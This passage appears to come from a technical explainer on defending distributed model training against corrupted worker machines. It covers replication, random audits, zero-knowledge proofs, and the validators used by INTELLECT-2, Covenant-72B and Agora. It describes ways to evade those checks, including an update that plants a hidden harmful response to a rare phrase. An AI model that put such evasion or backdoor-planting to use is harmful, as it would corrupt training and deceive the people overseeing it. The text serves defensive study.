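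For three machines and $f=1$, every machine has to process all three pieces, which makes nine gradient calculations. The server accepts the answer that two machines agree on. The proof that this many copies are needed applies the two-worlds argument for the one-half limit to the copies of one piece of data. Replication is still subject to that limit, because a piece can have at most $m$ copies, so $f$ must stay below $m/2$.

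Within that limit, replication removes the corruption error completely, so the trained model is identical to one trained without any bad machines, no matter what the bad machines send. This holds even if the adversary controls a different set of machines in every round, which defeats methods that rely on momentum.

Replication takes more computing time. In 2018 Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a large image classifier on 45 machines, five of them bad, with 11 copies of each piece. Replication raised the time for gradient calculations from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds per round. Communication took up much of each round, so the total rose only from about 30 seconds to 68. A server that used the geometric median needed 254 seconds, mostly to compute the median, so replication would compare less well with a robust rule that is faster to compute.

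Replication is less attractive in large systems. If 10 of 100 machines are corrupted, each piece needs 21 copies, and the system does as much useful work as 4.8 honest machines. If 100 of 1,000 are corrupted, each piece needs 201 copies, and the system does as much as 5.0 honest machines. The useful work is $m/(2f+1)$, which cannot exceed $1/(2\alpha)$, so adding machines at the same corrupted fraction $\alpha$ hardly speeds up training.

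Random grouping helps if the adversary has to choose which machines to corrupt before the server forms the groups. Suppose the server divides 100 machines, ten of them bad, into random groups of five and takes a majority vote in each. Bad machines form a majority in at least one group in about 13% of rounds. The server can then apply a robust rule to the 20 group results, since usually at most one is false. The system does the useful work of 20 machines instead of 4.8.

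Voting also requires honest machines to return identical results for the same calculation, but different chips may round it differently. The server can prescribe the order of every operation, which restricts the hardware, or it can accept replies that differ by less than some tolerance. A tolerance lets corrupted machines introduce small errors, which can add up over many rounds if they all point in the same direction.

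These checks assume that the server can give the same data to several machines. That is easy in a data centre or when volunteers train on public text. With four hospitals, one of them possibly compromised, each patient record would have to go to three of the four, and federated learning is meant to prevent that kind of sharing. Extra copies also don't protect against false data, because three machines that process the same mislabelled scan will all return the same result.

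### Random audits

A server that can do some of the work itself needs fewer copies of each piece. With $f+1$ copies, at least one comes from an honest machine, so any lie causes a disagreement. The server can then recompute that piece to get the correct answer and identify which machines lied. If it can tolerate some undetected lies, it can use a single copy and recompute only a random sample of the replies.

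Let the server recompute each reply with probability $p$. A machine that cheats in a share $q$ of $T$ rounds sends $qT$ false replies, and the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^{qT}.$$

With $p = 5\%$ and 1,000 rounds, the server has a 40% chance of catching a machine that cheats in 1% of rounds and a 99.4% chance of catching one that cheats in 10%. If the machine keeps cheating until the server catches it, an average of $(1-p)/p$ false replies get through first. That average doesn't depend on $q$, so cheating less often only spreads the same number over more rounds.

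| Share of replies audited | Chance of catching 10 false replies | Chance of catching 100 | Average number that get through first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 19 |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 4 |

Excluding machines once they are caught limits the total damage. Suppose ten of 100 machines are bad, a run lasts 10,000 rounds, and the server audits 5% of replies and expels any machine it catches lying. On average, the server accepts about 190 false replies out of nearly a million. Without exclusion, it could accept close to 100,000.

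The limit applies to the whole run, so all ten machines can still lie in the same round, and the server still needs a robust rule that can handle 10% corruption. An attacker can also wait until the end, when no later training will repair the damage. A machine that lies only in the last five rounds has a 77% chance of escaping detection.

Expulsion is also of little use if the machine can come back under a new name, because each new identity allows another 19 false replies on average. Some systems therefore require a deposit. If a false reply is worth $G$ to the machine when it gets through, and the machine loses $L$ when it is caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

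$$pL > (1-p)\,G.$$

With a 5% audit rate, the deposit must be worth more than 19 times the gain from one false reply. A deposit that large can deter a participant who wants payment without doing the work, but not a saboteur who values the damage more than the deposit.

An audit works only if the machine sends its reply before it learns whether the server will check it. Otherwise, a compromised machine could cheat only when it will not be checked. The auditor must also be honest. If the server asks a random other machine to repeat the calculation, the same attacker may control that machine too. With ten bad machines in 100, this happens 9% of the time, which lowers the chance of catching a false reply from 5% to about 4.5%. When two machines disagree, the server also needs a trusted calculation to decide between them.

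### Proofs of correct computation

An auditor needs a machine's data to repeat the machine's calculation, but a hospital can't hand over its records. Cryptography can in principle remove this obstacle. Before training, each machine publishes a **commitment**, a short fingerprint of its dataset that it cannot later match with different data. In every round, it attaches a **zero-knowledge proof** to its reply, which lets the server verify that the reply equals the gradient, at the current $w_t$, of the loss on the committed data. The proof reveals nothing beyond this fact. The server treats a reply without a valid proof as missing.

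A compromised machine can then only send nothing or follow the protocol on data it fixed in advance, which is data poisoning. Boudou and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs because such proofs rule out the oversized and reactive replies that help make Byzantine machines more harmful than poisoned ones. If a machine uses only part of its data in each round, the proof must also cover how it picked that part, because a machine that could choose its own examples would regain some ability to react.

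The proof does not show that the records are true. Suppose ten hospitals estimate the average age of their patients, the correct answer is 50, and three hospitals commit to invented records in which everyone is 120. Their proofs are valid, but the plain average is 71. Boudou and colleagues note that a proof can also confirm that the data lie in an allowed range. This limits the damage to a plain average, but the server still needs a robust rule to reduce it further.

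Most of the extra computation falls to the machine that produces the proof, because it must prove the arithmetic of the training step as well as carry it out. Some narrower tasks can be checked with less computation. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used a scheme called TOPLOC to check text that outside machines had generated with a language model. Each machine sends fingerprints of the model's internal values along with the text, and a trusted validator recomputes those values and compares them with the fingerprints. Making the fingerprints slows the machine by about 1%, and checking the text can be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

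These figures do not carry over to gradients. A language model generates text one word fragment at a time, whereas a validator already has the finished text and can process all of it in one pass. There is no such shortcut for gradients, so recomputing one takes about as much work as computing it the first time. With TOPLOC, the validator also sees the text, so the method would not protect a hospital's records. It does tolerate the small numerical differences between chips that make exact voting difficult.

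### What open training runs check

INTELLECT-2 is a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on mathematics and programming problems, with rewards for correct answers. Anyone could contribute a computer, but these outside machines only generated attempts at the problems, while a trusted cluster computed every gradient. The outside machines did about four fifths of the computing, but none could send an arbitrary gradient. The worst they could do was supply false attempts, so this division of labour already limited Byzantine machines to something close to data poisoning.

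Besides the fingerprints, the validators checked that each answer either reached the maximum length or ended with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%, because a machine might cut answers short to save computation. They also checked the probabilities of the chosen word fragments, which show an unusual pattern if a smaller model wrote the text. A fixed formula assigned the problems, so machines could not pick easy ones. The validators tested random subsets, usually within a minute, and a machine that submitted a bad file faced a penalty and expulsion.

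This design assumes that the validators and the coordinating servers are honest. It also leaves some room for false rewards, because the outside machines themselves ran the programs the model wrote to see whether they solved the problem. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a check that reported rewards lie within set limits, but a machine that marked a wrong answer as correct would pass it.

Lidin and colleagues had outside machines do the training in the Covenant-72B run of 2026. The validator tested whether updates were useful rather than recomputing them in full, which would have meant repeating work that took eight powerful GPUs about 20 minutes per update. It measured how much an update lowered the loss, and compared the improvement on the data assigned to that machine with the improvement on other data. An update should help most on the assigned data if the machine did its own work rather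 than copying another machine's update, so the validator gave a negative score to any update that helped more on other data. It tested only some participants at a time and kept a running ranking, so that one lucky or unlucky test mattered less.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of them had their updates included in the average. The validator left out weak updates and capped the number of contributors at 20, so the difference does not show how many participants were attackers. The finished model scored about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, so any attack that took place did little visible damage to its general ability.

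A test of usefulness still lets some harmful updates through. An update could lower the loss on ordinary text and also teach the model a dangerous response to one rare phrase, and the validator's small batches would almost certainly not contain that phrase. Those batches act as trusted reference data, and the validator can detect only damage that shows up on them.

Rewards can also create problems. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants for computing work. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), an earlier Bittensor project gave the entire reward to the winner, which encouraged participants to hoard their models.

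Agora, the system that trained a model on volunteers' machines, does most of its checks when a machine joins. Avraham and colleagues describe a gatekeeper that verifies the machine's identity, hardware and network connection, and confirms that it runs an unmodified copy of the training program. An admitted machine gets a signed credential that soon expires, so the operator can remove the machine by not renewing its credential. The operator's own machines hold the first and last parts of the model and do all the averaging.

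A contributor therefore cannot tamper with the averaging, but it can still send false weights for the part of the model it trains. It could also gain influence by overstating how many samples it has processed, because the average gives more weight to machines that report higher counts. The scheme relies heavily on the check for unmodified software, which is hard to enforce on a computer that somebody else controls. The program also shuts itself down when it finds invalid values in its gradients. This removes faulty machines, but a dishonest owner could disable the shutdown.

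The published fault tests concern machines that disappear. When Avraham and colleagues stopped up to five contributors midway through an averaging round, the remaining machines still exchanged more than 90% of the data. In experiments with a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines joined the averaging. During the public run, the loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run. These results support the crash model for admitted machines. If a contributor passed the entrance checks and then sent false weights, the operator's machines would include them in a weighted average, which has no protection of its own against a large false value.
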